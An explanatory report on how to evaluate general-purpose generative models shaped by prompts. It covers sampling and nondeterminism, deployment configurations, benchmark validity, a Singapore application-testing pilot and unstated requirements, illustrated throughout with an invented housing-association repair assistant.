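# Testing general-purpose generative models whose behaviour is shaped by prompts

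## What is under test when a model has no fixed task?

A generative model is a computer system that produces text, images, sound or other material in response to an input called a prompt. The best-known kind is the large language model, which underlies chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models on very large collections of text, then offer them to businesses and the public for uses that the developers do not choose. The same model may draft a contract or explain computer code, depending on the prompt. Testing a model means giving it prompts, collecting the outputs and judging them. Testers of earlier software had an advantage because they knew what the software was for.

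*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, distinguishes single-task systems from general ones. A single-task system estimates p(output | input), the probability of each possible output given an input. A general system has to estimate p(output | input, task), since the same English sentence might need translating, shortening or correcting. GPT-2 received the task as ordinary text, in the same string of symbols as the input. Users of current models also put both the task and the input in the prompt, so a tester studies p(output | prompt, settings).

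### How one prompt gives many outputs

A language model builds its output one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At every step the model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and the output so far. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

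p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can often choose. Separate software, called the decoder, picks one token and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer has asked for a refund and the vocabulary has only four tokens, each standing for a next step.

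| Next step | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask a clarifying question | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

A greedy decoder, which always takes the most probable token, would look up the order every time. A sampling decoder draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so at temperature 1 it would escalate about one case in five and deny about one in fifty. Even if denying this refund were a serious mistake, a tester who tried the request once at temperature 1 would see no denial about 98 times out of 100. Some decoders first discard the less probable tokens, keeping only the k most probable (top-k) or the smallest set whose combined probability reaches a chosen total (top-p).

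A model can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero, where most decoders are greedy or nearly so. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero to a large open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and got 80 different answers. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

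The answers differed because the server handles many people's requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes with the load. Batch size affects the order in which the chips add up long rows of numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which is enough to change the choice when two tokens have almost the same score. With software that kept the order fixed, all thousand answers were the same, but the software was slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

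Customers of a hosted model usually have no such remedy. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that hosted services don't guarantee identical outputs, and quotes a warning to that effect from the documentation of Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The underlying probabilities also shift a little. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured shifts with batch size and chip type in open-weight models of up to 12 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. How much this matters depends on the length of the output. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, describes the variation left at temperature zero as limited to the few items where two options are nearly tied. A long reply has many more places where such a tie can occur, and once two runs differ at one of them, the rest of the text may differ as well.

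Each output a tester sees is a sample from a distribution. The pass rate is an estimate of how often the model produces an acceptable output under the settings used in the test, which also affect the rate.

### A program, a classifier and a general-purpose model

A hypothetical housing association, a landlord that lets homes at low rents, wants software to deal with repairs. It could buy a conventional program that calculates the deadline for each job, commission a model trained on past requests to sort new ones by trade (a classifier), or describe the work in a prompt to a general-purpose model. A tester would need a different definition of success for each.

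| | Conventional program | Classifier for one task | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A priority code and a date, in a specified format | A request resembling those in the training data | Any text, including instructions, records and earlier messages |
| Correct output | The deadline that the specification dictates | The trade that a competent member of staff would choose | Any of the many replies that meet the requirements of the task |
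| Failure | Any departure from the specification | A wrong trade; the tester reports how often this happens | A breach of a requirement, which somebody first has to identify |

Testers of the classifier normally use a held-out set of examples with known answers, which the developer has kept out of training. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, attribute the usefulness of this method to the fixed task. The task determines what to test and limits the inputs, so a tester can cover them reasonably well and a second tester with the same data and measure can reproduce the result. Without a fixed task, they argue, evaluators lose these advantages and turn to general capabilities such as reasoning or linguistic understanding, whose link to performance on a particular job is "often quite tenuous".

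The older method also had flaws. Radford and colleagues had already complained that systems with good results on held-out examples behaved erratically on the wider variety of possible inputs. The argument is strongest for a model considered apart from any use. Once the association decides that its model will handle repair requests, it again has a target to test against. The inputs are still only partly bounded, because tenants can write about rent arrears or a neighbour's dog.

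In practice, a prompt seldom supplies the missing specification. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how people write prompts. They start with a few instructions, look at some outputs, notice what is wrong and add more. They rely on the model to fill the gaps with common sense, so they leave much of what they want unstated.

### Who writes the prompt

Testers cannot test a model on its own, because it needs a prompt, some settings and a machine to run on before it can produce any output. The configuration is the exact combination of model version, prompts, tools the model can call, settings and serving provider (the company whose machines run the model) used in a test. An application is a model together with the system prompt, data, tools and checks that fit it to one use. The system prompt consists of the standing instructions that the application places before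 every user's message.

The developer trains the model, the application builder fits it to a use, and the user makes a particular request. All of them may write part of the same prompt. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), the company's account of how its models should behave, gives each message a label. "Platform" marks text that OpenAI adds, and "developer" marks text from the application builder, not the model's developer. "User" covers what end users type and other data that the application passes to the model. The application attaches the labels. When instructions conflict, OpenAI intends its own to come first, the builder's second and the user's third, but how reliably a model follows that order needs to be tested.

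One organisation can hold two of these roles. OpenAI is both developer and builder of ChatGPT, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* includes a promise about the system messages it writes for ChatGPT. For longer supply chains, Wang and colleagues add adapters, who train an existing model further for some field, and integrators, who put it inside a larger product.

The roles also have different standards of success. Yang and colleagues point out that a user's prompt is typically a one-off and succeeds if the conversation produces one satisfactory answer. A builder's prompt has to work for people the builder will never meet, most of whom will not try again with better wording, so a developer's general tests cannot replace the builder's own.

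### The repair-request assistant

The housing association, which lets 6,000 homes, chooses the general-purpose model. (The association, its assistant and all the numbers are invented.) A member of its digital team, the application builder, rents an off-the-shelf model from a hosting provider and writes a one-page system prompt. Under this prompt, the model is to answer tenants politely, ask for missing details, mark each request as emergency, urgent or routine, and refer questions about rent to staff. The application also connects the model to the repairs database, where it can search for existing jobs at the tenant's address and add new ones.

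Tenants write in their own words, and one types, "bathroom ceiling dripping again, man came tuesday did nothing, baby in the house". The application searches the database and finds a plumber's note on Tuesday's visit. When the model replies, the prompt contains any standing text from the developer, the builder's page, the tenant's message and the plumber's note. A careless note may change the reply, even though the plumber is not the developer, builder or user and probably doesn't know the assistant exists.

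A good reply would connect the message with Tuesday's job, treat the leak as urgent and perhaps ask whether water is reaching the light fitting, although the one-page prompt does not mention light fittings. Many wordings would do equally well, so a tester cannot compare the reply with a single right answer. The tester needs a scorer, which is the rule, program, person or model that decides whether an output passes. A short program can check whether the model opened a duplicate job, but a surveyor may need to judge how urgent the leak is. A second language model could plausibly judge politeness using a rubric, a written scale that describes what an answer must contain to earn each mark.

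Scorers make mistakes as well. Yang and colleagues used scripts to check some requirements and a language model to check others. On a sample of outputs, the model's verdicts agreed with human ones 95.6 per cent of the time on average. This is a respectable figure, but it means that about one verdict in 23 differed from the human one. If the assistant misjudged urgency in 3 per cent of cases, a scorer of that quality could produce as many false alarms as there were real errors.

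The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* guide to automated evaluation advises evaluators to check automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that deciding to automate scoring can push evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can easily score. In the association's case, that would produce plenty of data on duplicate jobs and very little on whether the advice was safe.

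The same guide recommends that evaluators keep full logs and record the model version, provider, prompt templates, settings, safeguards and scoring method. The assistant's builder does not control several of these items.

| Part of the configuration | Who or what determines it | Can it change without the builder's knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Developer | Yes, if the application requests the latest version and not a dated one |
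| Developer's standing instructions and safeguards | Developer | Yes |
| Hardware, numerical precision, maximum prompt length | Hosting provider | Yes |
| Batch size | Load on the server | Yes, from one request to the next |
| Temperature and similar settings | Builder, or the provider's default | Only where the builder relies on the default |
| System prompt | Builder | Not unless a colleague edits it |
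| Tools and the code that assembles the prompt | Builder and software suppliers | Sometimes, through a software update |
| Records in the repairs database | Staff and contractors | Yes, throughout the working day |

A new model version can behave differently enough for customers to notice. Yang and colleagues compared dated versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o to simulate an unannounced update. Outputs from the August 2024 version were 48 per cent less likely to be easy to skim than those from the May version. Behaviour can also differ when the version is the same. The International Network warns that two providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. One may have stored the parameters at lower precision to save memory, or made an error in the template that arranges the messages.

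Hydari and Iqbal note that a seed, the number that makes a series of random draws repeatable, cannot keep a database row from changing. If the builder repeats the dripping-ceiling test a week later, the search may return a completed job, and the model may correctly give a different answer. To repeat the test under the same conditions, the builder has to save the whole text that the model received, including the plumber's note, and supply it again.

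To check for a degraded service, the International Network suggests running a small set of items and comparing the results with scores that the developer or others have published. Nobody has published scores for this association's repair requests, so its builder would have to make a baseline by saving perhaps fifty prompts with their scored outputs and rerunning the prompts every week.

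## What changes in evaluation when the model is a platform?

The model's developer could not have tested repair requests for the housing association. It sells the model as a platform, that is, for many uses that it cannot list in advance. Any test set it assembles will miss some of those uses, and the developer cannot tell how many.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define the generality of a model as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks. For a finite list of tasks, this is a weighted average:

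generality(M) = Σₜ q(t) × f(M, t)

Here f(M, t) is the score of model M on task t, from 0 to 1, and q(t) is that task's share of all uses. A platform's developer does not know q. If it hosts the model itself, it can use past requests as a guide, but customers keep adding uses. The developer of a model that people download and run themselves may see no requests.

The builder needs the score for one task, which even a perfectly accurate average would not provide. Suppose two models have the following scores on four equally common tasks (the numbers are invented).

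| Task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising contracts | 90% | 75% |
| Explaining code | 90% | 75% |
| Translating letters | 85% | 75% |
| Handling repair requests | 55% | 95% |
| Average | 80% | 80% |

A developer who had tested only the first three tasks would report 88 per cent for model A and 75 per cent for model B. The association would then choose model A, which fails on nearly half of the association's repair requests.

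Dhar and colleagues have a related objection to plain averages. Two models can have the same mean score even if one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other only on trivial ones, so they want evaluators to report how success changes as tasks become harder. Their method still requires a diverse and representative sample of tasks, and a platform's developer has no complete list of tasks to sample from.

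A good result for one use is also weak evidence about another. Wang and colleagues point out that prompts, further training and other adaptations can make the same model behave very differently on tasks that look alike. If a neighbouring landlord had tested this model on its own repairs and liked the results, the association would have good reason to try it, but the association's system prompt, database and tenants would still differ from the landlord's.

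### What to test once and what to test in each application

Some properties belong mostly to the model, and having every builder retest them would be wasteful. The developer or an outside evaluator can test them once for each model version, as long as the report includes the settings used. Other properties depend on facts that only the builder's organisation has.

| | Test once, at the level of the model | Test in the association's application |
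|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and local rules | Does the model know that water near a light fitting is dangerous? | Does it apply the association's own definition of an emergency? |
| General skills and local data | Can it search a database and use what it finds? | Does it find Tuesday's visit in this repairs database? |
| Languages and users | Can it read and write Polish? | Does it understand hurried messages from these tenants? |
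| Dangerous capabilities and consequences | Could it help someone to make a chemical weapon? | What happens to a tenant if it marks an emergency as routine? |

A poor result in the middle column can rule a model out, because a model that handles Polish badly will probably serve Polish-speaking tenants badly whatever the system prompt. A good result only means the model is worth testing further.

Dangerous capabilities also belong in the middle column for a practical reason. Someone who wants a weapon will not have an application built and tested first, so no builder is responsible for testing that use. The association's builder would also lack the expertise to judge the answers.

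### Can a benchmark measure general ability?

Developers usually report general skills as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a common scoring method. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji and colleagues (2021) argue that such scores cannot measure general ability. Their title alludes to a children's book in which Grover, from Sesame Street, visits a museum that claims to hold everything, but finds several rooms of oddly chosen objects and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

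Raji and colleagues compare the museum to influential benchmarks such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks. Researchers had treated progress on these benchmarks as progress towards general understanding of images or language. But each benchmark is a finite collection of items that people chose from particular sources for particular reasons. A high score shows that a system does well on those items. Anyone who calls it a measure of general ability also needs to explain what that ability consists of and why the items represent it. This objection concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure, and a larger collection would not remove it.

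Defenders of general measures can reply that scores on very different benchmarks tend to rise together. *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares 15 benchmarks, using pairs on which at least five of the same models had scores. It reports rank correlations, which equal 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A mathematics score is therefore almost as good a guide to a coding score as to another mathematics score.

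Even with these correlations, two benchmarks can disagree about which of two models is better. If the scores follow bell curves, a rank correlation of 0.68 means that about one pair of models in four would switch order between the benchmarks, and 0.79 means about one pair in five. Epoch AI also warns that a wide range of release dates inflates the correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. A builder normally chooses between models of similar age and price, for which the correlation is likely to be lower.

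Other researchers use factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could account for a whole table of scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applies it to 156 models and ten benchmarks, and a single factor explains 75 per cent of the variation. Earlier studies, reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found different numbers of factors. In a study of 29 models, comprehension, reasoning and language modelling were separate factors. Comprehension, the largest, explained only a third of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and it had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the model's size. Part of what looks like a general ability may be the advantage that larger models have on most tests.

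This evidence answers only part of the objection from Raji and colleagues. It shows that one benchmark can help predict another, which is useful whether or not the common factor should be called general ability. But all these tests are benchmarks, so the evidence doesn't show how well a model will handle a tenant's message about a dripping ceiling. Dhar and colleagues compared models on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The model with the higher puzzle score was not always the one people preferred. A few such reversals are compatible with a strong overall correlation, but they matter to someone choosing between two models.

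Benchmarks that resemble the work in question may be a better guide. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) describes a study that tried to predict ten models' results on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks. In most comparisons, benchmarks designed around occupations did at least as well as general ones, though ten models is a small sample. The paper's own analysis uses 421 configurations, hides one benchmark at a time and tests whether several factors predict the hidden scores better than one general index does. Its full title states that structural and predictive tests disagree about economic benchmarks, so the number of factors in a table of scores does not settle which score a builder should use.

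### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a current attempt to express general capability as one number. It combines results from 41 benchmarks, although few models have scores on all of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method, which places models and benchmarks on the same scale. It uses item response theory, a family of statistical models that examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. The expected score of a model on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

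expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a is the steepness of the curve. A computer estimates these values together by finding the ones that best fit the known scores. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150.

For an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1, the formula predicts a score of 27 per cent for a model at 140, 50 per cent for one at 150 and 73 per cent for one at 160. It can make these predictions even for a model that nobody has run on the benchmark, because results from other models have fixed the curve. In this sense, a combined index carries information about tasks a model has not been tested on.

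The predictions fit existing data well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one dimension closely approximates the results of 39 benchmarks. Epoch AI calls the main remaining pattern "Claudiness". The median correlation between individual benchmarks and the index was 0.90, and the lowest was 0.46. These correlations overstate the fit because every benchmark contributes to the index.

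For the repair-request assistant, the main problem is that nobody has plotted how performance on repair requests varies with the index. The builder could do this by running several models with known index values on a set of repair requests, but would then have direct results for those models and hardly need the index.

The index also describes a different configuration from the one the association will run. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of the models that academic papers evaluate, explains that the index takes a model's best score on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort and hosting provider. The association may well choose a cheaper setting. The benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and agentic tasks, in which the model carries out a series of actions with tools. None covers the association's rules or its tenants.

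Epoch AI acknowledges further limits in its guide to the index. A highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very good in its field. Developers can also optimise their models for well-known benchmarks, which makes the models look more capable than they are. Some evidence suggests that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. Epoch also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and a model can rank differently on these than on the general index.

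The association can sensibly use an index value to cut a long list of models to three or four worth testing on repair requests, but it cannot convert that value into a number of missed emergencies.

### Judging harm from the model alone

Lawmakers face a similar problem when they require developers to assess a model before release. Wang and colleagues argue that many of these rules come from a decade of experience with task-specific systems. Software that screens tenants, job applicants or borrowers always supports decisions about people, so all of it raises the same concerns about discrimination and due process. A general-purpose model can do this work too, but it can also write children's stories, which may contain unsuitable content, or computer code, which may have security flaws.

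These uses share the model's technical properties, such as its size and the amount of computing used to train it. Regulators like such properties because they are easy to measure, but Wang and colleagues consider them poor proxies for harm. A threshold for computing power could miss a small model used to spread misinformation and include a large one used to study the climate.

They have a similar objection to pre-release tests of harm, such as those in S.B. 1047, a vetoed Californian bill that would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. Harm also depends on what users do, how a builder implements the application and how an organisation responds to its output, and a test of the model alone includes none of these. The association could rent a model that recognises nearly every emergency and still leave a family in danger if the application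 sends emergencies to an inbox that nobody reads at weekends. A weaker model might do no harm in an office where staff check every message within minutes.

This argument is less persuasive for the most dangerous capabilities, and Wang and colleagues make an exception for some of them. They accept rules based on a model's technical properties if rules about uses and consequences are demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms. Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons is the obvious candidate, because penalties after an attack come too late. They note that an attack would also depend on capabilities in the physical world. A test of the model can therefore show how much help it gives, but not how likely an attack is.

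They also do not excuse developers from responsibility for what happens downstream. The few developers have great market power and keep control over core parts of the system. Wang and colleagues want regulators to examine the whole chain of events that leads to a harm, in which the model is one link.

### Seventeen applications in Singapore

In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, a trial of application-level testing. The pilot paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the participants were in Singapore and the rest came from eight other places. Each application had to be live or intended for release, and an outside firm had to test the application itself, not only the model inside it. Twelve applications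 served staff and five served customers or the public.

Inaccuracy was a priority for 15 of the 17 organisations. Nine were concerned about breaking rules specific to their use, and nine about harmful content. The testing firms often combined several sources of test data.

| Source of test data | Applications |
|---|---|
| Simulated unusual cases | 10 |
| Data specific to the application | 9 |
| Deliberate attacks (red-teaming) | 7 |
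| General benchmarks | 5 |

The firms used benchmarks for risks that are similar everywhere, such as toxic language and poor security, but not to check answers based on an organisation's internal documents. This is partly because the pilot's rules required firms to test a whole application, which was likely to require data about that application.

The applications show why general data would have missed important failures. Changi General Hospital's application summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up for patients. A standard measure of summary quality may give equal weight to every important fact, but leaving out the number of polyps from a colonoscopy report could make the whole summary unacceptable. One measure for Changi Airport's chatbot was how often it refused questions it should have answered. A Malaysian customer-service chatbot had to avoid offending local religious,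 cultural and racial sensitivities.

Many of the 17 pairs needed 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks for this work, and 13 had difficulty finding or generating relevant test data. Most used only a few hundred test cases, which is too few to find rare failures reliably. Catching a failure that occurs 0.01 per cent of the time with 99.99 per cent confidence would take about 92,000 independent prompts, not the roughly 10,000 that Guardrails AI, one of the testing firms, estimated in the pilot's report. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

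The pilot is good evidence of how specialists test applications, but it cannot show how often the applications failed or whether testing improved them, because the organisers did not ask to see the test results. Some of its advice also comes from firms that sell testing.

### When a score does not say what to fix

Most builders do not have a specialist firm to help them. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, for 45 to 60 minutes each. The participants' products ranged from clinical documentation to municipal services and mostly used models that other companies had trained.

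Some of them consulted public leaderboards when choosing a model. None ran a comprehensive benchmark suite to evaluate a product in use, and one described such suites as "bordering on useless". Twelve started with "vibe checks", trying the system informally and relying on their own impressions. Seventeen collected feedback from users and 15 worked with experts in the field. Only three actively used a language model as a judge, whereas most of the testing firms in Singapore did.

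Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning results into improvements, which is the gap the study's title refers to. Some results were too vague. One team learned from a tester that its chatbot seemed patronising, but could not tell whether to change the tone, reply length or order of the conversation. Other results were precise numbers with no obvious cause. A low score might come from the prompt, the search through the organisation's documents, the temperature, the model, or several of these together. One participant asked colleagues whether they would withdraw the product if it scored badly on how closely its answers followed the documents it had retrieved, and nobody answered.

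Van der Maden and colleagues studied a small sample, recruited partly through professional networks, which may favour people interested in evaluation. They also relied on what participants said they did. Newer models may fail less often than those of early 2025, but a builder cannot learn where the remaining failures come from just by using a better model.

Van der Maden and colleagues advise teams to write down the likely failures of each component, how to detect each one, and what to adjust if it occurs. Teams should then change one thing at a time and record the effect. For example, if the repair-request assistant opens a duplicate job, the builder should first check whether the search returned the existing one. If it did not, the fault is in the search, and paying for a more capable model would probably not help.

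At Changi General Hospital, the testing firm Softserve evaluated an application that uses a model to extract facts from medical reports and then makes a recommendation based on medical guidelines. Softserve compared the extracted facts with an expert's list. It also ran those facts through the guidelines' decision tree and compared the outcome with the application's recommendation. With both checks, the hospital could tell whether a wrong recommendation came from a misread report or a misapplied guideline.

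## What does a model do about requirements the prompt leaves out?

An output can miss a requirement even when no component is at fault. A requirement is a property that an output should have, whether or not it is stated in the prompt. For example, the repair-request assistant may find the right job in the database and follow every line of its system prompt, but still not warn a tenant about water near a light fitting because the prompt doesn't include that instruction. Yang and colleagues call the omission of essential requirements underspecification. An underspecified prompt allows several behaviours that are each valid but inconsistent with one another.

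When the prompt leaves out a requirement, the model still replies, and the probabilities it learned in training determine how often its replies meet that requirement. This rate is the model's default behaviour, and the rest of the prompt can change it. For example, the assistant might warn about electricity in 70 of every 100 replies about leaks, but in only 40 once the builder adds an instruction to keep replies short (both numbers are invented).

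### Why requirements go missing

Every prompt leaves out some requirements, because even a simple job has too many to list. The association's builder reasonably did not write that the assistant must not insult tenants or make up telephone numbers, but some omissions are mistakes.

| Reason for the omission | Example | What the builder can do |
|---|---|---|
| The builder forgot | The builder knows that a leak is more urgent in a home with a baby, but did not write it down | Work through a checklist of exceptions and priorities |
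| The builder did not know | Surveyors treat water near a light fitting as an emergency, but nobody has told the digital team | Ask surveyors, contractors and tenants |
| The builder expected the model to supply it | Replies should be in the language the tenant used | Test how often the model does this |

The model receives the same text in each case, so a tester cannot tell the reason from the outputs.

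An experiment with programmers suggests that people often forget to state requirements. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) asked 72 people who had studied requirements engineering to write a short program with GPT-4o. One group prompted the model as they liked. A second group first filled in a template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, constraints and acceptance criteria. A third group's template added edge cases, forbidden behaviour, tie-breaking rules and properties that must always hold. On hidden tests, the shorter template reduced failures by only 8.7 per cent, while the longer one reduced them by 47.2 per cent. The longer template supplied no facts about the task, so its users must have been able to work out the missing requirements once reminded to consider them. The hidden tests checked for the same kinds of mistake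 that the longer template covered, which probably increased its advantage.

Users leave gaps too, often because they lack the knowledge to fill them. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, a model that searches the literature and writes a report. They compared the first and last versions of 203 questions and found that the last version added information in 176 cases. Of these 176 first versions, 45 per cent lacked a limit such as a period or place, 37 per cent lacked a technical term and 33 per cent lacked a preference about the answer. Three researchers are a very small sample, but other users also lack terms they need, such as tenants who don't know the word "stopcock".

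### Sixty requirements, stated and unstated

Yang and colleagues measured how well models meet requirements that the prompt does not state. They tested models on giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining computer code, and compiled 20 requirements for each task. Some requirements came from published prompts. GPT-4o proposed the others by predicting likely failures or finding faults in the outputs of smaller models. The team kept a requirement if at least one of three people considered it important. The final lists included mentioning visa rules and making a product description at least 500 characters long.

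Each prompt consisted of a one-line description of the task and 10 of its 20 requirements. The first prompt contained requirements 1 to 10, the second contained 2 to 11, and so on, returning to the top of the list after requirement 20. Each requirement was therefore missing from half the prompts, while the number of instructions stayed the same. Yang and colleagues ran the prompts on 100 test inputs per task and checked every output against all 20 requirements, using the scripts and model judge whose verdicts they had compared with human ones.

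Yang and colleagues first tested GPT-4o, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, and OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers. Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered accuracy by 22.6 per cent on average, and by 93.1 per cent in the worst case. Even so, in 41.1 per cent of cases a model met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time, which the researchers describe as guessing the requirement. For o3-mini, this happened in 44.7 per cent of cases.

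| Kind of requirement | Number out of 60 | Guessed when unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 5 | 70.7% |
| Content | 45 | 39.9% |
| Style | 10 | 32.0% |
| Applies to every input | 36 | 53.2% |
| Applies only under some condition | 24 | 22.9% |
| Came from published prompts | 21 | 65.2% |
| Came from predicted failures | 14 | 40.0% |
| Came from observed faults | 25 | 21.5% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that models do well on format because, late in training, developers teach them widely shared preferences, such as opening with a summary. They did not test this explanation, and the figure for format is based on only five requirements. The low rate for observed faults is partly due to the method, since those requirements came from mistakes other models had already made.

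The result for conditional requirements is more robust, because models guessed them less than half as often as general ones even though the scoring favoured them. An output passed automatically if the condition did not apply to the input. For example, if a fifth of the travel requests involved a foreign country, a model that never mentioned visas would still score 80 per cent on the visa requirement.

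Many of the association's most important requirements are conditional, such as what to do if a tenant smells gas or has no heating in January. Prompt writers seem to overlook conditional requirements. Only three of the 21 requirements from published prompts were conditional, and models would have met most of the 21 without any instruction.

The defaults also varied from prompt to prompt. The standard deviation of accuracy across prompts was 8.9 per cent for an unstated requirement, more than twice that for a stated one. Some of the variation for stated requirements came from conflicts between them. After Yang and colleagues removed the conflicting requirements, the standard deviation fell to 0.8 per cent for stated requirements but was still between 7 and 8 per cent for unstated ones. For instance, safety advice for people travelling alone appeared with some prompts and not others, although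 it conflicted with nothing else on the list. Adding a line about tone to a prompt may therefore change how often the assistant mentions electricity.

### Defaults change when the model does

Yang and colleagues also compared three dated versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3, using the same prompts. Most results stayed the same or improved, but 22.9 per cent got worse. Accuracy on unstated requirements fell by more than 20 per cent in 5.9 per cent of cases, almost twice the rate for stated requirements.

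The 48 per cent drop in skimmable outputs between two versions of GPT-4o came from the product-description task, where one of these unstated requirements was that a shopper could pick out the key facts at a glance. The newer version was also 14 per cent less likely to mention customer support. A shop that relied on these defaults would have started publishing denser descriptions without changing its prompt, and its tests could all have passed if they covered only the prompt's instructions.

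Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between stated and unstated requirements to what developers try to improve. New versions tend to follow instructions better, so they tend to keep meeting requirements that the prompt states. A developer who changes the usual length or layout of answers may consider the change an improvement, and it will be one for many customers.

More recent models show similar changes. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) gave models programming prompts that contained tests and recorded whether the output kept them. Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 left out all the tests written in the programming language Rust, whereas Opus 4.6 kept all 28. In the smaller Claude Haiku line, version 3 kept the tests in Python documentation, version 3.5 removed them all and version 4.5 kept them again. Developers who had written software to handle one behaviour would have had to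 change it when a new version behaved differently, whichever behaviour was better.

Few builders seem to look for such changes. *When the Model Retires* (2026) studied open-source applications that had to replace a model its provider had withdrawn. Only 4.5 per cent of the programmers' notes on these replacements mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, and 11 per cent of the replacements added evaluation code. Some of the other programmers may have tested the new model without recording it.

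### Why stating everything did not solve the problem

Putting every requirement in the prompt is only a partial remedy, because models tend to meet each one less often as the list grows. Yang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. When the prompt contained one requirement, the models met it 98.7 per cent of the time on average. With 19, the average fell to 85.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 79.7 per cent for Llama. Later work has repeatedly found the same decline, according to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026).

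Some requirements conflict. In about 11 per cent of pairs, stating one requirement in the prompt lowered accuracy on the other by more than 5 per cent. An explanation of code for beginners, for example, is harder to write if it also has to describe error handling and software libraries. Other losses had no obvious cause, such as the 81.3 per cent fall in GPT-4o's accuracy on using analogies and examples when the prompt also included the other requirements.

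More detail can also mislead a model. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) describes programming problems that models solved more often from a vaguer prompt, usually because a technical term in the original had triggered a memorised but wrong solution. This happened on a minority of problems, so it is a reason to test detailed prompts rather than to write vague ones.

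Yang and colleagues then tried prompt optimisers, programs that rewrite a prompt to improve its results. They started from prompts with 19 requirements and used Llama 3.3. One optimiser, from OpenAI, rewrites a prompt without running it. Another, COPRO, proposes new prompts, runs them and keeps those whose outputs a model judge rates highest on a scale of 1 to 10.

They also built two optimisers that used the list of requirements. COPRO-R works like COPRO but scores each prompt by its average pass rate on all the requirements, including any it omits. The other optimiser chooses which requirements to include in the prompt. Nineteen requirements give more than half a million combinations, so it uses Bayesian search, a statistical method that picks the next combination to try based on earlier results.

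| Prompt | Explaining code | Travel advice | Product descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with 19 requirements | 75.4% | 80.3% | 83.5% |
| OpenAI's optimiser | 77.4% | 79.8% | 84.5% |
| COPRO | 80.4% | 78.5% | 86.8% |
| COPRO-R | 84.2% | 81.1% | 91.3% |
| Bayesian search | 77.3% | 81.0% | 92.2% |

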